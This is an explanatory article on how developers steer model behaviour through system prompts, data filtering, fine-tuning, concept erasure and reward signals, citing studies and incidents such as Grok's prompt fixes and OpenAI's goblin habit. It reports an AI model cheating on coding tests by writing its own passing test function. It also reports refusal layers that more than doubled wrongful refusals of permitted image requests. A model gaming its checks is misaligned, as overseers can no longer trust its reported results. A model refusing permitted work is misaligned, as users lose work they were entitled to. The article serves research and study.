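Removing lines from a system prompt one at a time will not reveal the cause of a fault if either of two lines is enough to produce it. If the fault needs both lines, removing either one fixes it, even though neither causes it alone. xAI named three lines but did not explain whether each was enough on its own or whether they acted together.

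To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 30% to 10%, a developer needs about 62 answers from each version of the prompt, or roughly 2,500 to test a 40-line prompt one line at a time. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of 40 harmless lines will also seem to matter by chance, so any line that seems to matter needs a second test. If a single line is responsible, removing half of the remaining candidates at a time is faster and can find one line among 64 in six rounds. If a fault appears only once in 1,000 answers, a developer needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at all.

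Removing a line also changes the prompt's length and arrangement, which can itself affect the output. When Anand and Chattaraj merely regrouped twenty instructions by category, the share that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fell from 62.7% to 50.1%. One precaution is to replace the removed line with a neutral one of similar length.

Deleting instructions from a system prompt cannot fix a fault that comes from the model's defaults. A week after the antisemitic posts, xAI described two such faults in its new model, Grok 4, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) documented them. When asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

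xAI added instructions to fix both problems. One required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to this second instruction, perhaps because the first version had left a gap. The public record of these edits shows what xAI changed, but it does not measure how well the changes worked.

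### How many instructions a model can follow

Each fix like this makes the prompt longer. Recent tests give very different estimates of how many instructions a model can handle, largely because they use different kinds of instruction and measure success differently.

Anand and Chattaraj combined up to twenty instructions on format, length, wording and content. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) used up to twelve, many of which apply to the whole text, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used up to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked for business reports containing up to 500 specified words. The software company Arize repeated that test with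 a larger vocabulary on newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026).

| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and Chattaraj | Share of instructions followed | About 96% with one; 20% to 60% with twenty, depending on the model |
| Vasileva | Answers that follow every instruction | Below 50% at seven for GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models |
| Eliav | Answers that follow every instruction | Claude Sonnet 5: 94% at ten, 24% at 40, 0% at 80 |
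| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Share of words included | 68% at 500 for the best model |
| Arize | Share of words included | About 99% up to 5,000 for GPT-5.5, with one dip |

GPT-5.5 could include thousands of required words but failed more than half the time to satisfy seven of Vasileva's constraints together. A required word has to appear only once, whereas a ban on a letter applies to every word of the answer. The two tests are also scored differently. An answer that includes 99% of 5,000 words leaves out 50, so it would fail a test that required all of them. Arize's result shows that models have improved a great deal at one narrow task, but not that they can follow a system prompt with 5,000 rules.

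Some of the decline comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model follows each of k instructions with probability p, and failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this gives 60% for ten instructions and 36% for twenty. Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints.

Individual instructions also become less reliable as their number grows. In Vasileva's data, the average pass rate for a single constraint was about

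72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹,

which falls from 72% for one constraint to 41% for eight. Eliav's results point the same way. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of its answers. If each rule had stayed as reliable, it would have followed all 40 in about 77% of answers and all 80 in about 60%, far more than it did. The added rules were mostly easier than the first few, which makes the decline more striking.

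Anand and Chattaraj combined instructions at random, so part of the decline they found comes from combinations that are impossible to follow. JSON conflicts with nine of the other 21 instructions in their collection, so any set of twenty that includes JSON contains at least seven of those nine. A model that outputs JSON can therefore follow at most 13 of the twenty, or 65%. Sonnet 4.6's 60% is close to that limit, but GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below it.

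Anand and Chattaraj also had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions once, grouping related ones, merging overlaps and stating priorities where they conflicted. For sets of eight to twenty instructions, this increased the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11.0 points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by 3.3 points, but it made no clear difference for Sonnet itself. Rewriting can help a weaker model, although GPT-5-mini still broke about two-thirds of the instructions when given twenty. In Vasileva's tests, asking the model to plan first did not help, and letting it correct its answer or choosing the best of five attempts let it handle only one or two more constraints.

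Formatting mattered less. Eliav found no reliable advantage for Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, over plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others, with changes of up to 8.7 percentage points in the share of 160 rules they followed. Order can matter in long lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models favoured earlier instructions, most strongly at about 150 to 200 instructions, whereas Vasileva found almost no effect of position with twelve or fewer.

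### Long conversations

A model that follows an instruction in its first answer may stop following it later. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested eleven models in simulated 50-turn conversations, with constraints taken from real users' requests. When the user gave one constraint at the start, the share of answers that followed it fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user gave three constraints at the start, the share that followed all of them fell by 38%. When the user added the three one by one, the share fell by 63%, partly because the task got harder as constraints were added.

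The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with a single constraint. Most of the others were open models, several of them small, so the averages probably overstate the problem for leading products. The constraints also came from the user's messages, and a system prompt might do better or worse.

Accuracy returned to its starting level whenever the user replaced the old constraint with a new one. This suggests that repeating an important instruction during a long conversation might help, although the user in these cases gave a new constraint rather than repeating the old one. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) distinguishes between recalling a constraint and keeping to it. A model can do the first without the second, so asking it whether it remembers the instruction is a poor check.

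### Conflicts with the user

Users who mean no harm often ask for something the system prompt rules out. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on conflicts such as a system prompt that required at least ten sentences and a user who wanted fewer than five. When given one constraint alone, the models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the system prompt and the user's request conflicted, the models followed the system prompt only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average and seldom mentioned the conflict.

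*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider spread between models. It tested eight open models on 41 conflicts over matters such as language, format and tone. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, but how often they followed the system prompt in a conflict ranged from 10% to 96%.

The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, to test whether models give the system prompt priority. Moving an instruction to the system prompt made Google's Gemma-4-31B 45 points more likely to follow it over the other instruction, but made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely to do so. Developers therefore cannot assume that the system prompt has priority.

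Labeling conflicting constraints can help a model follow the system prompt. Geng and colleagues numbered the two constraints and added a rule about which takes priority, which raised compliance with the system prompt from 14.2% to 75.8% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 47.0% to 71.4% for GPT-4o. In a real product, however, users do not label their requests. It is often simpler to avoid the conflict by writing an exception into the instruction, such as "Answer in under 50 words unless the user asks for more detail."

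### Amplifying a system prompt

If a model follows a system prompt too weakly, a developer with access to its token probabilities can strengthen the prompt's effect without training the model. Dong and colleagues do this with contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions under two system prompts and amplifies the difference. The method resembles guidance in image generators.

Before choosing each token, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Let z_s be the scores under the developer's system prompt and z_d the scores under a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." The new probabilities are

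p_α = softmax(z_s + α(z_s − z_d)),

where α sets the strength. At α = 0, the model behaves as usual.

Suppose the developer wants the chatbot to talk like a six-year-old, and a user asks for the melting point of iron. The next token can begin either a childlike answer or an exact one.

| | Childish answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 5% | 95% |
| Six-year-old prompt, α = 0 | 40% | 60% |
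| Six-year-old prompt, α = 1 | 89% | 11% |
| Six-year-old prompt, α = 2 | 99% | 1% |

The odds of the childish answer are about 12.7 times higher with the six-year-old prompt than with the default prompt. Each further increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds by the same factor.

Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On a benchmark of checkable instructions, setting α to 1 improved strict accuracy by 8.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 1.1 to 2.5 points for the other four. The paper gives an average gain of 5.2 points, but the gains in its main results average about 3.1. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

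The method had larger effects when the prompt asked for something that went against the model's training. Without it, Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 91% of problems correctly when told to act as a student who is bad at mathematics. With the method applied at α = 2, this fell to 11%. But the model's accuracy when told to act as a good student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

A well-chosen contrasting prompt can reduce such side effects. In another test, the system prompt limited Llama-3.1-8B to one subject, such as medicine. Dong and colleagues compared the default contrasting prompt with one that described an overly helpful assistant that answers everything.

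| Contrasting prompt | α | Relevant questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% |
| Default assistant | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% |
| Default assistant | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% |
| Overly helpful assistant | 1 | 98.2% | 44.1% |
| Overly helpful assistant | 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% |

With the default contrast, Llama also refused many legitimate questions. Acceptance of relevant questions fell in all five models, although the paper describes it as stable. In Llama, the more specific contrast achieved a similar refusal rate for off-topic questions while causing far fewer refusals of legitimate ones, but it made Qwen-2.5-7B refuse fewer off-topic questions than before.

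Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation for each answer, because the model has to process two prompts. It also needs the scores for all tokens, which users of commercial models generally can't obtain. It amplifies whatever the prompt does, so a badly written instruction would probably do more harm.

### What published prompts reveal

xAI publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, and Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps. Readers can see what a company asked its model to do and, where earlier versions remain available, when the wording changed. They can also infer which faults the company noticed. Platformer describes Drew Breunig's review of a 17,000-word Claude prompt, in which he found many "hotfixes", short additions that address problems discovered after release. One told Claude that Donald Trump was president, because its training data ended in October 2024. OpenAI's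 later instruction against mentioning goblins was a similar patch.

Readers cannot tell from a published system prompt whether it matches the text in use. A product may add tool descriptions, search results or other instructions while it runs, and xAI's July 2025 incident began when a code update added instructions that the company had meant to retire. The wording also does not show how strongly a line affects the answers, because that depends on the model's weights. If the company sells access to the same model, outsiders can run the published prompt with and without a line and measure the difference. The public product may still behave differently, since it can use other settings or hidden text.

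## Changing an image model's training data and weights

A prompt rewriter doesn't change the image model's defaults, so they return whenever the rewriter misses a request. To change the defaults, a developer has to change the training data or the model's weights. Changing the data usually means retraining the model, which Smith and colleagues describe as often too expensive to be practical. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and costs less.

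### Filtering the data

A model that has never seen a certain kind of picture is unlikely to draw it well. OpenAI used this approach to keep DALL·E 2 from producing graphic violence and sexual content. The company had hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and removed the unwanted ones before training:

1. It wrote a specification of each category to remove.
2. It collected a few hundred pictures that belonged to the category and a few hundred that did not, and trained a classifier on them.
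3. It had people label further pictures where the classifier was likely to be wrong. To find false alarms, they labelled pictures it had flagged. To find misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, noted which prohibited pictures they tended to overlook, and searched the dataset for similar ones.
4. It ran the classifier on the whole dataset, with a threshold that favoured catching every prohibited picture over keeping every harmless one.

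The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's policy. OpenAI accepted this loss because teaching a model something new through further training is much easier than making it forget something.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content, as intended, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men.

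OpenAI suggests two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI could use captions to check the effect on a large scale because the filters had processed only the images. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%.

These reductions seem too small to explain the "ceo" pictures. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) ≈ 48% of their combined total. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance, as image models often do. OpenAI gives no counts for the "ceo" pictures, so the size of the change is uncertain.

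### Reweighting what remains

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures from a dataset that had equal numbers of each, so two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training loss for every dog picture restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including each one twice.

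For real data, nobody has to list the affected categories. OpenAI trained a second classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, drawing equally from both. Each remaining picture then received the weight

w(image) = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog example, a dog has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered data and a cat about 43%. Their weights are 1.5 and 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

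The second classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would identify exactly which pictures the filter had kept. These pictures are all more common in the filtered data by the same factor, so they would all get the same weight and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but not identify the individual pictures the filter had kept.

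When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model on the biased examples. In the weighted captions, the loss of "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% loss of "man" became a gain of 1%. (OpenAI's text reverses the two words when it gives the final figures, apparently by mistake.)

The method is meant only to undo the damage done by the filter. Its target is an unfiltered model that already draws mostly male executives, so that bias remains. Reweighting also cannot restore anything the filter removed completely, because no pictures of it are left to reweight.

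Very large weights could also lead a model to reproduce its training pictures, because weighting a picture heavily is like repeating it in the data. OpenAI had found that predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures, almost all of them simple graphics with many near-copies in the data. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. The model trained on the smaller dataset reproduced no training pictures in a test of 50,000 prompts, and people slightly preferred its output.

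For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This kept more of the training data, including more pictures of women, but left more for later safeguards to catch. An early version could still produce sexual content, sometimes for innocent prompts, so OpenAI added a classifier that checks finished pictures. When the classifier flags a picture, the system generates it again, steering away from what triggered the flag.

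OpenAI does not report how much the looser filters changed the share of women. The early trial of DALL·E 3 produced mostly images of women, but the company's 2025 test produced mostly images of men for prompts such as "a doctor". The two tests used different prompts and different instructions for rewriting them, so neither result isolates the effect of the filters.

### Adding examples

A developer can also add images of subjects missing from the training data. In its March 2025 system card for 4o image generation, OpenAI reported that the model still generated mostly men and mostly white people, and said it planned to include more diverse examples in post-training.

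Adding balanced examples to an unbalanced dataset reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. If 20% of the pictures of engineers in a dataset show women, adding the same number of new pictures, half of them showing women, raises the share to 35%. Fine-tuning on the new pictures alone can have a stronger effect because the old ones no longer counteract them, but the model may lose other abilities.

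Captions matter too. A picture captioned "a woman engineer" mainly teaches the model to follow the word "woman". If the caption is just "an engineer", the same picture affects what the model draws when a prompt doesn't specify the engineer's sex.

*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, from the company Runway, describes an early attempt to reduce such biases in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers combined lists of ethnicities, genders, professions and age groups into prompts, then fine-tuned the model on images generated from them. Runway reports that its fairness score improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender. A low starting score can make such percentages large, so they do not show how close the model came to an even split.

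### Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

Adding examples changes the output distribution indirectly. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, set the distribution itself as the goal, so their method has to judge a whole batch of pictures at once. To balance women and men, each round of training works as follows:

1. The model draws a batch of pictures from one prompt, which asks for a photo of the face of someone in a particular occupation.
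2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's.
3. The program draws a random set of target labels, with equal chances for "woman" and "man", and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change. It averages over all possible sets of labels to find how often each picture would be assigned each label.
4. If a picture would receive the same label at least 80% of the time, that label becomes its target. Other pictures have no target in that round.
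5. The loss rises when the classifier disagrees with a picture's target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a batch of ten pictures shows two women and eight men. The pictures are ranked by the classifier's estimated probability that each face is a woman's. The first four are assigned "woman" in 99.9%, 98.9%, 94.5% and 82.8% of the random sets, so the two women stay women and training pushes the two men closest to the classifier's boundary towards "woman". The fifth and sixth pictures have no target, because a fair process often produces six of one sex and four of the other. The last four remain men.

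Two further terms protect the rest of the picture:

L = L_align + λ_img L_img + λ_face L_face.

L_align is the loss from step 5. L_img penalises differences from the picture that a frozen copy of the original model generates from the same random noise. This penalty is strongest for pictures that already match their target and weakest for faces that need to change. L_face penalises faces that do not resemble any in a collection of real photographs. The λ values set how much each term counts.

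The training also needed an approximation of the gradient, which determines how to adjust the weights. A diffusion model builds a picture in about 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The exact gradient multiplies effects across these steps, and it became so large and erratic that the loss did not fall in 1,000 rounds. Training worked when Shen and colleagues instead treated the input to each step as fixed and gave every step equal influence.

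The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. It ranges from 0 to 1 for two sexes and from 0 to 0.5 for the study's four racial groups.

| Version | Gender bias | Racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Fairness sentence added to the prompt | 0.55 | 0.35 |
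| Fine-tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A gender bias of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84% to 16%, and 0.16 to a split of 58% to 42%. Some of the remaining bias is sampling noise, because a model equally likely to depict a man or a woman would still score about 0.10 with the gender test's 60 pictures per occupation. The prompt in the comparison asked for fairness in general terms and did not name a sex or race, so the table does not show that fine-tuning beats the method OpenAI used for DALL·E 2.

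Training for either gender or race did not improve the other, and training could also disturb a third attribute. The share of people over about 39 fell from 20.2% to 14.7% after the model was fine-tuned for gender and race. Shen and colleagues then added age to the training, with a target of 25% for this older group, and reached 24.8% without losing the other gains. The method can therefore target unequal shares, but the developer has to list every attribute that matters.

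### Effects outside the training prompts

All the training prompts had the same simple form. Shen and colleagues also tested the trained model on 40 captions from real pictures, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Its gender bias was 0.32, while using the fairness sentence instead gave 0.51. Racial bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30, a much smaller improvement than on the simple prompts, so part of the training's effect was limited to prompts like those used in training. Adding sports, personal descriptions and styled prompts to the training reduced the bias on all of them, but it seemed to produce more faces that mixed male and female features.

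To look for side effects, they compared pictures from 19 prompts by ordinary users. Most were close to the originals, and a request for a painting of a woman still produced only women. The share of Asian women in those paintings rose, but the share of Black and Indian women did not. Some faces and cartoons looked less natural, and the rapper Snoop Dogg became harder to recognise. These are the lead author's impressions of a small set of pictures, so rarer side effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

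The choice of weights also affected quality. The main results came from LoRA on the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers. Training the part that draws the picture scored about as well on bias, but sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier labelled as one sex and a human observer saw as the other. Training had changed the classifier's output without changing what people see, so a developer who fine-tunes against a classifier should have people check some of the pictures.

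Training took about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 384 processor-hours. LoRA on the text encoder reduced gender bias to 0.23, and a soft prompt of only five optimised vectors reduced it to 0.24. The original model could evidently draw both sexes for most occupations when given the right input.

### FairImagen and the direct prompt

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) also works on the image model's input, but without training the model. It edits the prompt embedding, the list of numbers that the text encoder produces from a prompt. Because the words stay the same, the method is closer to activation steering than to prompt-level steering.

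The method first compares the embeddings of prompts that mention different groups, such as "a lady playing computer", to find the directions in which the groups differ. It then projects each new embedding onto a space that excludes these directions but keeps as much other information as possible. Since this alone tends to produce androgynous faces, the method then moves the embedding a random distance towards one group.

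Fu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3 with 12 pictures for each of 100 occupations. A fairness score of 1 means the groups appear in equal shares, and 0 means only one group appears.

| Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Picture quality in the gender test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.574 |
| ForcePrompt: adds a request such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.601 |
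| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.541 |
| FairPrompt: names a group in each prompt, in equal numbers | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.586 |

For gender, the score is twice the share of the rarer sex, so that share was about 8% without intervention, 28% with FairImagen and 37% with FairPrompt. The researchers call FairPrompt an upper bound because someone tailors the prompt to each picture. They claim only that FairImagen beats other methods of its kind, the closest of which scored 0.547.

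Naming the group in the prompt gave the best result, while asking the model to avoid bias did little. A summary table elsewhere in the paper lists prompt-based methods as not reducing bias strongly, but the FairPrompt row contradicts this. Fu and colleagues object that such prompts take a lot of work, but a prompt rewriter can write them automatically, as OpenAI's did for DALL·E 2. Even the upper bound may be too low. FairPrompt asked for equal numbers, so a perfect model should have scored 1, but a perfectly balanced set of pictures would score only 0.79 with a detector that misses as many women as Face++ does.

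FairImagen did better on prompts whose historical context implies a man. For "a middle ages blacksmith", FairPrompt added women, while FairImagen drew mostly men. The same happened with prompts such as "the Pope" and "the King of France". This is an advantage over adding words to every request, but the comparison doesn't represent rewriters that first check whether the request leaves the person's sex open. The test also covered only a few prompts.

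### Removing a concept from the weights

Sometimes a developer wants an already trained model to stop drawing something altogether, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. By then it is too late to filter the training data. Concept removal, also called concept erasure, instead changes the model's weights so that prompting with the concept's name no longer produces it.

One widely used approach, ESD, works like guidance in reverse. Let p_c be the original model's prediction with a prompt that names the concept, and p₀ its prediction without a prompt. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) gives the target for removal as

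p* = p_c − η(p_c − p₀) = p₀ + (1 − η)(p_c − p₀).

Training makes the model's prediction for the concept match p*. When η is 1, the prompt has the same effect as an empty one. When η is 2, the prompt pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it pulled the picture towards it before training. Other methods, such as UCE, directly calculate new weights for the layers through which words affect the picture, instead of training them gradually.

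A model stores related concepts in overlapping weights, so removing one can damage others. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, using 5,056 prompts built from 79 everyday objects and attributes such as "small", "red" and "wooden". Before removal, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested object about 92% of the time. Across six removal methods, that rate fell to between 53% and 67% for objects that should have stayed. The drop was larger for objects more similar to the removed one. Attributes could also move to the wrong object, so that after the removal of "couch", a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

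In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) deliberately tested concepts related to the ones they removed. For example, they removed "cat" and asked for tigers, or removed one painter and asked for others with a similar style. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier recognised the requested concept.

| Version | Removed object | Similar objects | Removed artist | Similar artists |
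|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

UCE preserved the most and removed the least. Receler removed artists most thoroughly but also lost two-thirds of the similar ones. Removing Edgar Degas, for instance, changed the style of pictures in the manner of Mary Cassatt. UCE did far better at preservation here than in the tests by Saha and colleagues, where it preserved only about two-thirds of the other objects. Their prompts combined several attributes, which may have exposed damage that simpler prompts did not.

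Removing a concept from a model can lower the quality of its pictures even when their subjects remain recognisable. After UCE removed "cat", a score for freedom from visible distortions fell from 87.7 to 72.4, although the method generally had little effect on the recognition of similar objects. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of pictures also preferred the quality of those from the original model.

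Developers can give the removal method a list of concepts to preserve. When Amara and colleagues removed "cat" with tigers and panthers on the list, pictures of those two animals improved, though some distortions remained. But more cats reappeared as the list grew, and removed concepts can also return in other circumstances.

Methods from 2026 reduce the damage without eliminating it. *Robust Concept Erasure* limits the change to layers that respond differently to the concept than to an empty prompt, and trains the model to keep the part of its prediction unrelated to the concept. The method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) preserved other concepts better than an earlier method, AdaVD, but removed Mickey Mouse less well when it had to remove other characters at the same time. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports the best compromise among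 the methods it compares for celebrities, artistic styles and fictional characters, though not for nudity. These results support filtering data strictly before training, as OpenAI did, when a model must never draw something.

### Refusing a request instead

A product can also refuse requests without changing the image model. For 4o image generation, OpenAI added a refusal that triggers when a user asks for a picture in the style of a living artist. This does not affect the model's ability to produce similar styles, because its weights do not change.

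ChatGPT's chat model learned in post-training to decline requests that violate policy, and it does this before the image generator runs. Separate classifiers also block prohibited prompts and finished pictures. OpenAI tested the system with the classifiers alone, then with the chat model's refusals added. Some test requests came from red teams, people who try to provoke prohibited outputs, and others came from a program that imitates them.

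| Requests | Outputs within policy, classifiers alone | With refusals added | Permitted requests served, classifiers alone | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teams | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red teams | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the human red teams' requests, refusals reduced violations from 4.5% to 2.9%. They also more than doubled the share of permitted requests that the system turned down, from 5.9% to 14.4%. Red teams look for requests near the boundary of what is allowed, where a chat model is most likely to misjudge them. Both effects were smaller on the real-world scenarios, where violations fell from 7.1% to 6.8% and wrongful refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%.

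## Changing a text model by fine-tuning and reward

A chatbot's tone, the words it uses most and how readily it disagrees come largely from post-training. Developers change them by fine-tuning the model on new examples or by changing the reward signals in reinforcement learning. Because every request uses the same weights, a change meant for one kind of conversation can also affect others.

### How examples and rewards change the weights

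At each point in an example, fine-tuning raises the logit, or score, of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others. The push on each score is proportional to

1 − p for the example's token, and −p for every other token,

where p is the token's current probability. Suppose that the model gives "bug" a probability of 60% and "goblin" 1%, and the next word in the example is "goblin". The push is +0.99 for "goblin" and −0.60 for "bug". If the model had already given "goblin" 99%, the push would be only +0.01. Fine-tuning therefore changes a model most where the examples differ from what it would have written anyway.

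Reinforcement learning applies the same push to the model's own responses, multiplied by how far each response scored above or below the average. If four responses to a request score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the multipliers are +2, 0, 0 and −2. In the simplest methods, every token in a response gets the same multiplier. If the best response happens to contain a goblin metaphor, training makes the metaphor more likely along with everything else in that response. Over many requests, these accidental effects tend to cancel out, unless the reward signal gives higher scores to responses with goblin metaphors.

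Training also strengthens unwanted behaviour that earns the same reward as the wanted kind. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small model wrote programs and received 3 points if its program passed the real tests or if a test function it had written itself ran without an error. Cheating therefore had the same maximum reward as solving the problem.

The push on the scores works through the weights, which is why it affects other requests. After one small training step on a request x and response y, the probability of some other response y′ to another request x′ changes by approximately

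Δ log p_θ(y′ | x′) ≈ ηA · [∇ log p_θ(y | x) · ∇ log p_θ(y′ | x′)].

Here η is the step size and A is the multiplier from the reward, or 1 in fine-tuning. Each ∇ is a list of how strongly a probability depends on each weight. The product of the two lists is large when both probabilities depend on the same weights in the same way. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studies a model that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code, testing whether the lists for the code and the answers align.

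Most of what determines a model's answer stays the same when only the system prompt changes. If training rewards a habit under one system prompt, the habit will therefore tend to appear under others, unless the training data also includes examples that discourage it there.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI was investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and it checked these words because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses and asked about them. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

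GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and this time OpenAI found where the mentions were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for it, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt that asked for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its number of mentions per response, compared with that of all other responses combined, was

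(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78 times as high.

The parts of the prompt quoted by OpenAI call for playful language but do not mention creatures, so the prompt could explain only part of the habit. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

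OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the reward had no bias and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time. The size of the advantage is also unknown, but a small one could have been enough because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly.

OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without that prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This would happen if training had raised the word's score by the same amount everywhere, because adding a fixed amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor under any prompt. For example, if the rate rose from 2% to 10% under the Nerdy prompt, a rate of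 0.03% elsewhere would rise to about 0.15%.

Later training can spread such a habit further, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for fine-tuning. Outputs that mention goblins train the model to mention them more often, and those mentions then appear in the next set of examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

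OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. If Nerdy's users switched to other settings and saw goblins mentioned at the usual rate for those settings, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds with no change to the weights. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model itself had improved.

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit had spread beyond the prompt where it began. OpenAI has not reported training a comparison model without the reward, which would test the explanation more directly.

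Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt as a stopgap. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes the instruction, which appears twice in the prompt and forbids mentioning goblins, five other named creatures, and animals in general unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins.

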